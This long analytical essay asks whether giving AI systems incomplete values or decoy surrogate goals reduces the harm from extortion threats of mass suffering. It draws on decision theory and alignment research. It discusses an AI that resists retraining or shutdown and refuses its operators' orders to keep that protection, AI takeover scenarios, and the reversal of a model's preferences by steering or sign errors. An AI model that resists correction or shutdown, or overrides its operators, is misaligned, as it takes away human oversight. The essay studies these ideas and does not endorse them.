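Expected harm depends on four factors: the chance of a threat, the chance that the AI refuses, the chance that the threatener then carries out the threat, and the harm if it does. Leaving things out of the AI's goals doesn't directly change the third factor, which depends on what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat and what it has committed to do. Merged labels and their alternatives differ in how they affect the other three.

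**Merged labels** should lead to fewer threats of mass suffering, because threateners have less to gain, but they also make the AI more likely to refuse the threats it still receives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone threatens an AI with complete values, and the AI refuses one such threat in ten. The chance of a refused threat is 2%. If merged labels make the AI refuse nine in ten, that chance rises to 18% unless people make fewer threats. Merged labels don't reduce the harm from a threat that someone carries out, so they reduce expected suffering only if they bring the chance of a threat below about 2.2%.

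An AI that avoids every impact its operators haven't approved can't meet a threatener's demand for a tenth of what it manages unless someone has approved that. It will therefore refuse nearly every such demand, and a threatener who knows this has little reason to threaten it.

However, a threatener could also exploit the AI's aversion to having an impact. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* describes an AI that begins to suspect it is in a box built by hostile aliens, who will make anything it does have enormous effects unless it influences its operators the way they want. If the AI's penalty for having an impact has no upper limit, this threat is as bad as any it can imagine. The passage recommends capping the penalty, and also suggests that the AI shouldn't model other minds at all, so that it never works out what such aliens might do. A more ordinary threatener could try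 the same thing by arranging for the AI's refusal to set off a disaster. Whether this would work depends on whether the AI counts other people's responses to its refusal as its own impact.

Threats of suffering also have very little effect on an AI with narrow task goals. If an AI cares only about finishing a vaccine design by Friday, a threat to cut off its electricity might sway it, but a threat to torment a billion minds would not. The same passage proposes splitting a job into stages and giving each to a separate copy of the AI that doesn't look beyond its own results. A copy that finishes in an hour has no reason to care what a threatener might do next year. An AI like this may also have less to concede, since its job gives it control of fewer things. A threatener might still carry out a threat it had already committed to, and the AI would do nothing to stop it.

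Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and proposes an AGI with no values of its own. It would defer entirely to its human operators, and wouldn't mind if they changed it or shut it down. He worries that any values an AGI has about the world will become distorted as it improves itself, and may eventually lead it to attempt a violent takeover. An AGI without values would also have no concern for suffering, so a threatener couldn't exploit that concern directly. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms, writes that no AI company is working on this strategy.

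**A floor on the utility function** keeps more of human values. Stuart Armstrong's *Change utility, reduce extortion* considers an AI whose utility has no lower limit, so another AI could threaten it with unlimited harm. He proposes setting a floor so low that the world would be extremely unlikely to fall below it unless an AI deliberately pushed it there. Every outcome below the floor would then count as exactly as bad as the floor itself.

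With a floor of −100 in the running example, the AI would concede at most 0.05 × 200 = 10 to avert mass suffering. A floor at 0 gives the same result as merged labels. A lower floor mainly affects the harm. If tormenting a billion minds brings V from 100 down to −1,000, and each mind counts equally, then tormenting about 180 million is enough to bring it to −100. A threatener gains nothing by threatening to torment more than that. The floor reduces the harm by about four-fifths in this case, but the suffering of 180 million minds would still be horrifying.

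Armstrong accepts that some people will dislike an AI that doesn't distinguish between terrible outcomes, so he offers a second version. This AI ranks outcomes below the floor correctly against each other, but rates none of them worse than one exactly at the floor. An extorter would then aim for the floor itself, and an AI stuck there would prefer things to get a little worse. Armstrong acknowledges that the utility function is strange around that point, but says the AI would almost certainly not end up there by accident.

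A floor also doesn't protect against threats to take away something very good. If people flourish on thousands of planets and the AI values this at 10,000, it would concede up to 500 to avoid a 5% chance of everyone dying. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that an extorter could wait until things were going well before making its threat. The AI might foresee this and stop improving the world at some point to avoid attracting extorters. The commenter recommends a ceiling as well as a floor. Someone replies that a ceiling would almost guarantee missing the best outcomes.

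*corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* proposes accepting that tradeoff in a limited AI. All the AI's utilities should lie between 0 and 1, and its everyday work should cover most of that range, so that it rates the worst outcomes as little worse than ordinary failures. It should also stop and raise an alarm if its decision depends on a possibility with a probability below 0.0001%. A threatener with a 5% chance of following through could then extract at most 5% of the range, and a threat that relied on a tiny chance of an enormous disaster would trigger the alarm. However, the AI would care little about the difference between a thousand victims and a billion.

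Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked whether any utility function leads to good outcomes when an AI maximises it but not to bad ones when an AI minimises it. Armstrong suggested choosing two excellent outcomes and having the AI value one at 1, the other at −1 and everything else at 0. Baumann quotes this answer approvingly. If a sign error makes the AI pursue the outcome valued at −1, people still get an excellent outcome, though not the one the developers planned.

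The strongest threat against this AI would be to create the second paradise, which would be good for everyone except the AI. But threats of mass suffering would still be useful. Suffering counts as 0, as does anything else that prevents the first paradise, so a 5% threat of mass suffering is worth a concession of up to 0.05. A threat of the second paradise is worth twice as much, but few threateners could carry it out, and a company that can only create suffering will threaten that instead.

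Armstrong says his answer depends on which gambles between possible worlds the AI can actually choose. An almost perfect world counts as 0, so the AI would give it up for a 1% chance of the first paradise and a 99% chance of mass suffering. The proposal merges far too many labels for an AI that has to act in an uncertain world.

| Form of incompleteness | Chance of a suffering threat | Chance that the AI refuses it | Harm if carried out |
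|---|---|---|---|
| Merged labels | Lower, unless suffering is the cheapest threat | Higher | Unchanged |
| Approved impacts only | Lower | Close to certain | Unchanged |
| Narrow task goals | Lower | Close to certain | Unchanged |
| Utility floor | Somewhat lower | Somewhat higher | Lower |
| Two excellent outcomes | Lower if the threatener can create the second paradise | Higher | Unchanged for suffering, a benefit for the second paradise |

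Most of these changes reduce expected suffering only by making threats rarer, so they depend on threateners knowing about them. The floor also limits what a threatener has reason to do. It would therefore help even if threats stayed just as common, as long as threateners knew where the floor was and the AI didn't refuse many more threats.

### Humane and indifferent AIs

Another version of the extortion argument concerns rivalry between AIs. Suppose two AIs are equally powerful, but one shares human values and the other wants only to make paperclips. The paperclip AI can threaten the humane one with mass suffering, but the humane AI can't make the same threat in return because the paperclip AI wouldn't mind. If they have many disputes, the paperclip AI may gradually gain control of more resources.

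The humane AI could threaten to destroy the other AI's paperclips, but that AI can't have fewer than zero. If it values all its paperclips at 100 and having none at 0, it would concede up to 5 to avoid a 5% chance of losing them all. The humane AI would concede up to 55. They differ because people consider some outcomes far worse than death. An AI that hated staples as much as people hate torture would be just as easy to extort, even though making staples would cause no suffering.

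One reply is that the humane AI may be more willing to carry out its threats. Destroying paperclips hurts nobody, and most people accept some threats as legitimate, such as a police officer's warning to an armed man. A counterthreat to destroy everything the paperclip AI had made might deter it from starting a dispute. This would reduce the humane AI's disadvantage but not remove it, because the humane AI can lose 1,100 and the paperclip AI can lose at most 100.

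Another reply is that humane values might not recommend giving in. Many people would back down if someone could really torture everybody. Others would refuse on principle, or would deny that a threat to a billion people justifies a concession a million times larger than a threat to a thousand. If human values set such limits, an AI that shares them would be harder to extort than the one in the example. It might also follow one of the decision theories that recommend refusal. But as the last section explained, refusal works only against threateners who predict it, and it is riskiest when the threatened harm is greatest.

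The humane AI may also have more allies. If a dozen AIs care about suffering, they could punish a threatener together, whereas the paperclip AI might have to defend its paperclips alone. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers this a weak reason to spread humane values as widely as possible, because extorters are also more likely to target values that more agents hold.

All of this assumes the two AIs are about equally strong. If the humane AI has a large head start, or its developers can inspect other AIs closely enough to spot preparations for a threat, it may be able to stop the paperclip AI from getting the means to cause mass suffering. The paperclip AI's indifference would then give it little advantage.

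## Where incomplete values fail to protect and where they add danger

Language models learn from human writing, so they already contain information about what people dread. To keep an AI from learning that some fates are worse than death, developers would have to remove much of history, medicine and religion from its training data. Even then, a threatener could describe the harm in the threat itself. Yudkowsky would prefer an early AGI not to contain this information at all, but that looks infeasible for any system built like today's.

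### Knowing and caring

An AI can know that people dread an outcome without dreading it itself, and a threatener can exploit only the AI's own dread. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the risk of vast future suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, makes a similar distinction about mistakes in an AI's goals. He is sure that an AGI would eventually understand what people meant it to do, but he isn't sure it would care.

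The protection against extortion therefore requires developers to change what an AI cares about while leaving its knowledge alone. Nobody knows how to do this reliably with a language model. Such a model has no list of outcomes with a score for each, so researchers have to infer its preferences from its answers or its internal activity.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) measured this activity for moral, economic and grammatical value, for example by comparing models' internal responses to virtuous and harmful actions, or to expensive and cheap objects. In many models, the patterns for these kinds of value were more alike than they should have been, and removing a pattern changed the model's behaviour. If a model represents good deeds and good sentences in partly the same way, training it to treat torture as no worse than death might also change how it treats everyday cruelty. This is a guess,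 but developers would have to rule it out.

Developers would also struggle to confirm that the change had worked. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews research in which models show structured priorities when values conflict, but those priorities shift when researchers ask open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) describes a way to read a model's priorities from its internal activity, which might be a better check. The same method can also steer those priorities, and the paper warns that steering can weaken a model's safeguards. An attacker with access to the model might be able to undo the developers' work.

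Merged labels also deter only threateners who know about them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used 150,000 queries to compare language models with World Values Survey respondents, and found that advanced models have a fixed core of values and don't reflect the diversity found among people. A threatener who had studied a few such models might therefore feel confident about the next one's values. If that model had merged labels but still talked about torture the way the others do, the threatener would wrongly expect it to give in.

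So an AI's knowledge of suffering doesn't by itself defeat the proposal. But the proposal requires developers to separate what the AI knows from its goals, and they can't yet do this or prove to an outsider that they have.

### Threats against the AI's operators

The company can instead threaten the people who direct the AI. These people have complete human values, so in the running example they would give up as much as 55 to avoid a 5% chance of mass suffering. If they order the AI to hand over a tenth of what it manages, an obedient AI will do so regardless of its own view of suffering.

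Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a fully aligned AGI will work towards bad outcomes if the humans it serves have thoughtless or malicious goals, because it pursues their goals. They think many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they believe other approaches could avoid this. An operator who gives in to a threat isn't malicious, but the AI receives the order to meet the demands in the same way as it would receive a malicious order.

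The operators may be easier to threaten than the AI, because a criminal can threaten them or their families in person. They may also be worse than the AI at telling whether the company's commitment is real, so they might give in to a bluff.

Developers could respond by requiring both the operators and the AI to approve any large transfer. The operators would pay up to 55 and the AI only up to 5, so the company could get at most 5. If either could pay alone, the company could get 55.

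This rule would preserve the protection, but only by making the AI refuse direct orders from its operators. The AI would have to distinguish a concession made under threat from an ordinary sale, which is often hard. It would also have to resist being retrained or switched off, or the company could demand that first. Safety researchers mostly want AI systems that don't resist retraining or shutdown. For an AI that does as it is told, merged labels offer almost no protection from a threatener who can reach its operators.

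Obedience creates another danger if the operators themselves want to make threats. The Task AGI in Yudkowsky's proposal avoids impacts that its operators haven't approved, but they could approve a data centre full of suffering minds. An AI that cared about those minds would have a reason to refuse.

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* is an essay about this problem. (An "exfohazard" is information that leads to bad outcomes if much of society knows it.) It argues that describing a hell to an AI takes about as much information as describing a utopia, because one is the other with its sign reversed. Developers with crude tools would therefore be very unlikely to build a hell by accident. Those with tools precise enough to build a utopia could also build a hell, so the outcome would depend on who was in charge.

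The essay claims that if an AI enforced most people's preferences on the whole future, the result would be worse than annihilation. One commenter replied that most humans want good things for humanity in the abstract, and asked who would prefer such a future. The author answered that many people want terrible fates for groups they hate. Neither offered much evidence, but the argument requires only that a few such people control a powerful AI.

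### Learning what people value without learning what they fear

The reader who doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue also asked whether, under the proposal, the AI would never produce that information or would be forbidden from storing it. Yudkowsky's merged labels partly answer this, because the AI wouldn't learn from the labels themselves that torture is worse than death.

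The AI could still infer it from milder cases. Suppose labellers score lives by their level of constant pain, which ranges from 0 to 10. A life without pain gets a score of 100, a life at level 2 gets 70 and a life at level 4 gets 40. Lives at level 7 or above get 0, the same as death. An AI that saw only the milder cases might continue the straight line and give level 10 a score of −50. To prevent this, the labellers have to include examples of severe pain, which means describing the outcomes that Yudkowsky would rather keep away from the AI. They may also miss some, such as new ways for a digital mind to suffer.

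Health economists already estimate values that their surveys can't record. They measure quality of life on a scale where 0 is being dead and 1 is full health. Surveys regularly find that some people consider certain states of health worse than death, but the standard survey doesn't let them rate a state as more than moderately worse. As Manski and Mullahy (2025) explain in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, analysts have treated this limit as a measurement flaw. Analysts commonly estimate the missing values with a statistical model that assumes people's true valuations follow a bell curve.

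Suppose the lowest possible answer is −1, and 84% of respondents choose it. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the model's estimate of the average valuation is −2, which is below the lowest possible answer. Manski and Mullahy warn that these estimates can change a great deal if the valuations don't follow a bell curve. A capable AI might have better methods and far more evidence about what people fear.

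Whether the AI would use that evidence to change its behaviour depends on its goals. If it is trying to discover what the labellers really care about, it will treat merged labels as a flawed measure of this and try to recover what is missing. It has no reason to do so if its goal is to follow the labels as they are.

Some experiments suggest that a preference can be very near its opposite inside a language model. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, trained two small versions of Llama 3.2 on dilemmas with two options. A model might learn, for example, to prefer honesty over justice. They then subtracted the original model's internal numbers from the trained model's to isolate what the training had changed.

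When they reversed this whole record and added it to the original model, they got garbage, because they had also reversed what the model had learned about following instructions. So they used two other models with opposite preferences to estimate the instruction-following part, and reversed only the rest. The larger model then acquired the opposite preference, and in all but one combination of task and language it was at least 97% as accurate as a model trained directly for that preference.

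These results are mildly reassuring about accidents, since the crude reversal destroyed the model's usefulness, but less so about someone who reverses a preference on purpose. They also support merging labels, because if training gives an AI no preference between death and torture, there is none to reverse. But Agarwal and Choudhury worked with models of one billion and three billion parameters, and with choices between two good things. A large model's attitudes to torture and death may not behave the same way.

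An AI that understands what people value will therefore also understand what they fear. Merged labels could still keep that understanding out of its goals, as long as the AI treats the labels as final.

### The price of indifference

An AI with merged labels will make some terrible choices even if nobody threatens it. Suppose it has to choose between two defences against a hostile rival. One carries a 10% chance that everyone dies, and the other a 9% chance of mass suffering. If neither disaster happens, people flourish.

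| | 10% chance of death | 9% chance of mass suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Complete values | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | 0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 1,000 = 1 |
| Merged labels | 90 | 0.91 × 100 + 0.09 × 0 = 91 |

Complete values strongly favour risking death. The AI with merged labels treats the two disasters as equally bad and picks the less likely one. By complete values, a 10% chance of death is only as bad as a 0.9% chance of mass suffering, so the AI accepts about ten times more risk of mass suffering than it should.

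The AI also has little reason to help once things are very bad. Suppose another company already runs a billion suffering minds, and that the value of the world falls steadily from 100 with no such minds to −1,000 with a billion. At about 91 million suffering minds, the value reaches 0, which is as bad as everyone being dead, and the AI counts anything worse as equally bad. It would therefore make no effort to rescue 900 million of the minds if the other 100 million had to keep suffering.

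The same thing can happen with one person. Another reader of Yudkowsky's article imagines a severely ill person begging for death. The AI would refuse, because the person might recover and enjoy life again, and it considers the agony in the meantime no worse than death. People disagree about whether doctors should help patients die, but few would want the decision to depend on the assumption that no suffering can be worse than death.

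Some health economists make that assumption for convenience. *Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to compare health policies that rules out health states worse than not living at all. According to the paper, this is at odds with much of the field, but including such states would raise conceptual difficulties. Suppose a treatment moves 1,000 people from a state worth −0.5 to one worth 0.5 for a year. On a scale that includes negative values, it gains 1,000 years of healthy life, but if the scale stops at 0, it gains only 500. A health service with a limited budget might then fund something else that gained 600.

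Caring about suffering can also lead others to cause it. Reducing Suffering gives the example of "mercy releases", a Buddhist tradition of freeing animals that would otherwise die. It has become a business in which people buy animals specifically to release them. Some organisations have ordered birds in bulk, and hunters have waited to recapture the freed birds and repeat the process. The birds suffer because buyers care enough to pay for their release, much as the company would build suffering minds because it expected the AI to pay for their relief.

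This drawback may be acceptable in an AI that designs vaccines and rarely has to choose between death and agony, but it is much harder to accept in one that runs power plants or defends a country. Those are also the systems that control enough to be worth threatening, so merged labels could often do the most harm in the AIs that would gain most from them.

Developers could try leaving the comparison open instead. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) explains that standard decision theory assumes complete preferences, which means that an agent either prefers one of two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. By this definition, an AI with merged labels has complete preferences that include a tie, and any slight advantage, such as a disaster being 9% likely instead of 10%, breaks the tie. An AI with incomplete preferences would have no preference between death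 and mass suffering, and a slight advantage wouldn't necessarily give it one.

One way to build such an AI is to give it two utility functions, one with complete values and one with merged labels, and have it prefer an option only when both rank it higher. The functions rank the two defences differently, so the AI could ask its operators. They also give different rankings if the company makes a threat that is 5% likely to be real and demands a concession worth 10. Conceding scores higher under complete values (90 against 45), while refusing scores higher under merged labels (95 against 90). If the AI refuses a demand whenever the rankings differ, the company can get no more than 5.

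This would seem to combine the protection of merged labels with better choices elsewhere. However, the AI would again need to tell demands from ordinary choices, and the company could still threaten the operators. The theory is also unsettled. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that, for agents with enough gaps in their preferences, a standard rule for choosing between gambles conflicts with another plausible rule. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed the difficulty of distinguishing indifference from incompleteness as early as 1954. A threatener who could observe only the AI's choices would have the same difficulty.

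### Near misses

An AI that cares about nothing human has no particular reason to keep people, or minds like theirs, in existence, while an AI with goals close to human ones may keep a great many of them and get something important wrong. Tomasik calls the second case a near miss, in which developers come close to giving an AGI human values but fall slightly short, possibly with disastrous results.

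In one of Tomasik's examples, people ask an AGI to fill as much of the universe as it can reach with happy creatures. The AGI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates brains with severe mental-health problems. He expects each mind to suffer far less than it would if a sign error made the AGI aim for suffering, but there would be an astronomical number of them.

Whether incomplete values make this more likely depends on what is missing. Suppose each happy mind is worth 1, each miserable mind −10 and an empty world 0. With the same resources, an AI can create 100 minds carefully or 200 minds with less care.

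| | Careful method | Cheap method |
|---|---|---|
| Happy minds | 95 | 160 |
| Miserable minds | 5 | 40 |
| Score with complete values | 45 | −240 |
| Score if any world worse than an empty one counts as 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Score if each miserable mind counts as 0 | 95 | 160 |

An AI that treats every world worse than an empty one as equal to an empty one still counts misery as bad in better worlds, so it chooses the careful method. An AI that doesn't count misery as bad at all chooses the cheap method and creates eight times as many miserable minds. Developers who wanted to merge labels would have to make sure they merged them for whole outcomes rather than for each life, because the instruction "treat anything worse than death like death" could mean either.

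The second omission would protect better against the company's threat. An AI that counts a miserable mind as 0 would lose nothing if the company created a billion of them, so it would concede nothing to prevent it. But the same omission also makes the AI careless about creating such minds itself.

Tomasik similarly concludes that the safest moral theory to give an AGI depends on what might go wrong. If the sign of the AGI's goals might be reversed, the safest theory would be that only happiness matters, since the reversed AGI would try to prevent happiness but have no reason to create suffering. But that theory would be dangerous in the example of the badly made minds, where the safest theory would be that only suffering matters, because an AGI that held it wouldn't try to fill the universe with minds.

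An AGI that cared only about suffering would be catastrophic in another way. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on the duty of states to regulate AI, points out that people will always find some way to suffer, so an AI told to minimise human suffering could best do so by ending humanity as soon as possible. Such an AGI would also be extremely easy to extort with threats of suffering, since nothing else would matter to it.

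Small errors in an AI's values can cause a disaster, at least in theory. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. If both trains turn, they crash. The AI could agree with people about the other three combinations and still value the crash most. With 20 switches there are more than a million combinations, and an AI could agree with people about all but one of them and still aim for the worst. Cross and colleagues also prove that when the possible states of the world form a continuous range, any test that allows even a small amount of disagreement will pass some goals that are best satisfied by the worst possible outcome.

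Cross and colleagues build on a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found conditions under which leaving any one of the things people care about out of an AI's goals always leads to catastrophe. Cross and colleagues show that including everything may not be enough, because the AI can still give each thing the wrong weight. A restaurant AI that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may give up all satisfaction to serve more meals. An AI that made the same trade between the number of minds and how bearable their lives are would be a near miss.

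None of this shows that such errors are likely. Cross and colleagues stress that they proved only that catastrophic goals could pass the tests, not that training would tend to produce them, and they admit that the goals in the continuous case aren't very natural. To reduce the danger, they suggest building AIs that don't maximize any goal. In one proposal, the AI would choose from among the best few per cent of its options instead of always taking the single best.

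Tomasik also isn't sure that near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI that wanted only paperclips might run simulations of minds in terrible pain if they were useful for its work, whereas an almost-human AI might know to avoid the worst agony. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create far fewer sentient beings than one that understood it. DiGiovanni likewise writes that aligning AI with human intent appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks.

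One of Tomasik's calculations supports leaving concern for suffering out of an AGI's values. Suppose that by default the future would contain a millionth of the suffering that an AGI could create. An AGI that opposed suffering could prevent at most that millionth. If giving it this concern carried more than a one-in-a-million chance of a sign error that made it create as much suffering as possible, the concern would do more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view. The calculation assumes that a sign error is the only accident worth worrying about, but an AI that ignored suffering could cause a great deal of it without one.

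Near misses are therefore a strong objection to leaving the badness of suffering out of an AI's goals, but a much weaker objection to merging only the worst outcomes.

### Whether values stay incomplete

An AI judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now, so even a capable AI that noticed what its developers left out might not put it back. If an AI with merged labels built a successor with complete values, the successor would choose a 10% chance of death over a 9% chance of mass suffering. The original AI would score that choice at 90 and the other at 91. The successor would also concede more to threateners. Thinking harder about ethics wouldn't change this, unless the AI's goals already gave it a reason to act on its conclusions.

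Complete values might even be less stable than incomplete ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article points out that if developers have good reason to remove the worst outcomes from an AI's goals, the AI may have the same reason to remove them itself. An AI that feared blackmail or a stray cosmic ray might choose to merge its own labels.

An AI is more likely to complete its values if its developers told it to find out what people would want after careful thought. An AI that has left some comparisons open could also settle them more easily than one that ranks the options as equal. A successor with complete values would never choose an option that both of the original AI's utility functions ranked below an available alternative, so the original AI would have no firm objection to building it.

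An AI's operators may also complete its values by answering its questions. In a discussion under *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, its author suggests that an AI's willingness to accept correction may be temporary. The AI starts out unsure what its operators value and asks them often. Their answers make it more confident, so it asks less and eventually acts on its understanding of their values without asking. A commenter replied that developers could design an AI to remain open to correction above all else. If they don't, every answer that reveals how much the operators fear torture brings the AI closer to complete values.

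The developers may instead replace the AI. The bad choices described above would be a good reason to do so, and customers might not want to depend on an AI that is indifferent between death and torture. A threatener could wait for the replacement, or commit now to threatening whichever system comes next.

Merged labels may therefore last only as long as people want them to. This is less of a problem because Yudkowsky proposed them for early AGIs. Temporary protection would be enough if people used the time to learn how to build an AI that could care about the worst outcomes and still resist extortion. Otherwise, they would delay the danger until the AI controlled more and threateners had better ways to prove their commitments.

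### How the forms of incompleteness compare

The table covers threats of mass suffering made against the AI itself. Wherever the AI obeys its operators, a threatener can still coerce them.

| What the AI's goals contain | Exposure to threats of suffering | Accidental suffering | Failure to prevent suffering by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete values | High | Low, unless an error reverses the goals | Low |
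| Merged labels for whole outcomes | Lower, though suffering still works as well as death | Higher, because the AI accepts too much risk of it | High once the world is already worse than death |
| No comparison between death and worse | As low as with merged labels, if the AI refuses when its values disagree | Lower than with merged labels, if the AI can ask people in time | Depends on what people tell it |
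| Happiness counts, misery doesn't | None from threats to create suffering minds | High | Almost total, unless relief would make the victims happy |
| Approved impacts or narrow tasks only | Very low | Low if the task is limited and the operators are careful | Almost total, unless the operators order it to help |
| Only suffering counts | Very high | Low, but the AI has a reason to end humanity | Low |

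## Surrogate goals that give the threatener a harmless target

Instead of removing something from an AI's goals, as merged labels and their alternatives all do, developers could add something. If the AI hated some harmless event as much as it hates mass suffering, the company that wants a tenth of the AI's resources could threaten to cause that event. The AI would give in about as often as before, but nobody would suffer when it refused and the company carried out the threat.

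A surrogate goal is a goal added to draw threats away from what its owner cares about, and violating it does the owner no harm. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky considered a similar idea independently.

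Baumann imagines someone who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so people can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her utility function so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If this works, extorters will threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay them, because she now finds the sphere horrendous. But if she refuses and they carry out the threat, they make the sphere and she stays alive.

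Bob can try the same thing. Suppose Alice's timer is real and Bob refuses to pay one time in five, as in the earlier example. He now comes to hate the lighting of a certain lamp as much as losing $10,000. Lighting the lamp costs Alice $499, a dollar less than pressing the button, so she connects her timer to the lamp.

| On average | Alice threatens Bob's money | Alice threatens to light the lamp |
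|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bob pays | 80% | 80% |
| Bob's loss from paying | $800 | $800 |
| Bob's loss from executed threats | $2,000 | $0 |
| Alice's gain | $700 | $700.20 |
| Joint loss | $2,100 | $99.80 |

Bob still loses $800 to extortion. A working surrogate goal changes only one of the four factors in expected harm, the harm of an executed threat. If it redirected nine in ten threats, the expected agony in the earlier example would fall from ten million years to one million.

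### What a surrogate goal has to do

A surrogate goal shouldn't distract the AI from its ordinary work. Baumann suggests choosing something so rare that it never comes up unless someone makes a threat, which is why his sphere has such an exact diameter. Alternatively, the AI could mind a sphere only if someone created it to carry out a threat. The AI would then have to recognise threats, which are hard to distinguish from trades.

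The surrogate also has to be separate from the original goal. If the woman who fears death adopted the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a death threat would violate both goals at once. Even when the goals are separate, a threatener may want to threaten both. Suppose Bob thinks Alice is only 6% likely to follow through. To extract $1,000, she has to threaten him with more than about $16,700 of harm. He hates the lamp only as much as losing $10,000, so she connects her timer to both the lamp and the button. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal without an upper limit. If Bob hated each additional lamp just as much, Alice could threaten him with the equivalent of a $20,000 loss using two lamps alone.

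Threateners choose threats based on what they believe about the target's goals. If Alice wrongly believed that Bob hated the lamp, she would threaten to light it and he could ignore her, so he has a reason to pretend to hate it. Alice knows this, so she may suspect Bob of pretending even if he has really adopted the surrogate goal. In that case she will threaten his money, and he will respond as he would have without the surrogate goal, so adopting it has left him no worse off.

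A little suspicion is enough to produce this result. If Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob is pretending and would never pay to stop the lamp, she expects him to pay 72% of the time instead of 80%. Threatening the lamp is then better for her only if lighting it costs less than about $71. If she puts the chance above 12.5%, she will threaten his money even if lighting the lamp is free.

Once Bob hates the lamp, he has a reason to hide his hatred, because anyone who finds out can threaten to light the lamp. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. An AI's developers could avoid the problem by building in the surrogate goal from the start, and threateners might be able to check for the goal by running a faithful copy of the AI.

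Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, finds that it is hard to make a surrogate goal credible without changing the AI's ordinary behaviour. Outsiders have strong evidence that an AI cares about suffering if it often acts to prevent it, but no such evidence for a surrogate goal that never comes up. The AI could visibly spend resources guarding against platinum spheres, but that would waste resources it could use for its original goals. Reading the AI's goals directly would be better, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model.

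### Neutrality and retaliation

Baumann also wants a surrogate goal to leave threats exactly as attractive as before. The platinum sphere in his example would weigh roughly 880 kg, so a mugger would find it much easier to threaten murder. A rich criminal might prefer threatening to make the sphere, because death threats are illegal. A surrogate goal that makes extortion easier leads to more of it. The cost of violating the goal can also change with mining technology or the demand for platinum.

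He therefore recommends a surrogate that is about as hard to threaten as the original goal in every situation. In the running example, the developers might choose a particular meaningless calculation and have the AI hate each hour of it as much as an hour of suffering minds on the same computers. The company would pay the same for chips and electricity either way. But employees who would refuse to torture minds might agree to run the calculation, so the surrogate would still be somewhat easier for the company to threaten.

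Threateners, by contrast, object to changes that make extortion less profitable, and they may punish targets to discourage such changes. Suppose Bob is thinking of moving his money into a trust that can't pay ransoms. Alice might vow to destroy the money of anyone who does this. Vowing to light the lamp wouldn't deter Bob, because he doesn't hate it yet. By the same reasoning, a company might create suffering minds to punish developers for merging labels.

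Baumann doesn't think the risk of punishment is decisive, and he suggests that a firm policy of refusing threats might still be valuable. But he proposes adopting a neutral surrogate goal before trying anything that hurts threateners, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate.

Surrogate goals are harder to use when a threat can have many targets. Suppose a dozen AIs care about suffering and would each concede up to 5 to prevent it. One threat to create suffering minds could extract 60. If every AI has a different surrogate goal, a threat against one surrogate extracts only 5, so the company may go back to threatening suffering. If they all share a surrogate, an AI that cares only slightly about suffering may have to concede to threats that would otherwise have targeted the others. Ideally, AIs with similar goals would choose similar surrogates, but Baumann sees no clear way for them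 to coordinate on something so arbitrary, and each might be tempted to choose a rare surrogate that attracts fewer threats.

### Costs that only the threatener knows

If Bob knew all of Alice's costs, the lamp would have to be only very slightly cheaper than the button. But Alice may know better than he does how each threat would affect her reputation or how other people would react. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who privately knows her payoff from carrying out each kind of threat. She threatens the surrogate goal only when that is the cheaper threat for her to execute. On average, the surrogate goal saves the target

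*chance of execution × harm to the original goal × chance that the surrogate is cheaper to violate*

A threatener whose threat is cheaper to carry out can also get a larger concession. Baumann models this with the Nash bargaining solution, assuming that the threat is carried out if the two sides fail to agree. If the threat is fully credible and the lamp is $100 cheaper than the button, Bob has to concede $50 more.

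Suppose Bob loses an average of $2,000 to executed threats without a surrogate goal, and Alice's cost for each kind of threat has a standard deviation of $100. With these invented numbers, Baumann's formulas give the following results.

| How much cheaper the lamp is than the button, on average | Chance that Alice threatens the lamp | Bob's average saving | Bob's average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
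| $0 | 50% | $1,000 | $28 |
| $100 | 76% | $1,520 | $60 |
| $200 | 92% | $1,843 | $103 |
| $300 | 98% | $1,966 | $150 |

The lamp has to be a few hundred dollars cheaper to draw away nearly all the threats. This is worth it for Bob because an executed threat against his money would be so costly. If executed threats cost him only $100 on average, making the lamp $200 cheaper would cost him more than it saved. Baumann likewise thinks avoiding very bad outcomes could plausibly justify the worse bargaining position. But he assumes in his model that the threatener always makes a threat, so he doesn't count the additional threats that a cheap surrogate would attract.

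### Whether the AI would keep the decoy

Yudkowsky considers an AGI whose goals combine V, the exact description of what people value, with a decoy called W. According to W, the worst possible event is someone writing a certain long number on a piece of paper. He gets the number by applying SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, to the word "Nopenopenope" and adding 17. Extorters would threaten to write the number. W would also help with sign errors, since an AGI with reversed goals would fill the universe with pieces of paper instead of tormenting people.

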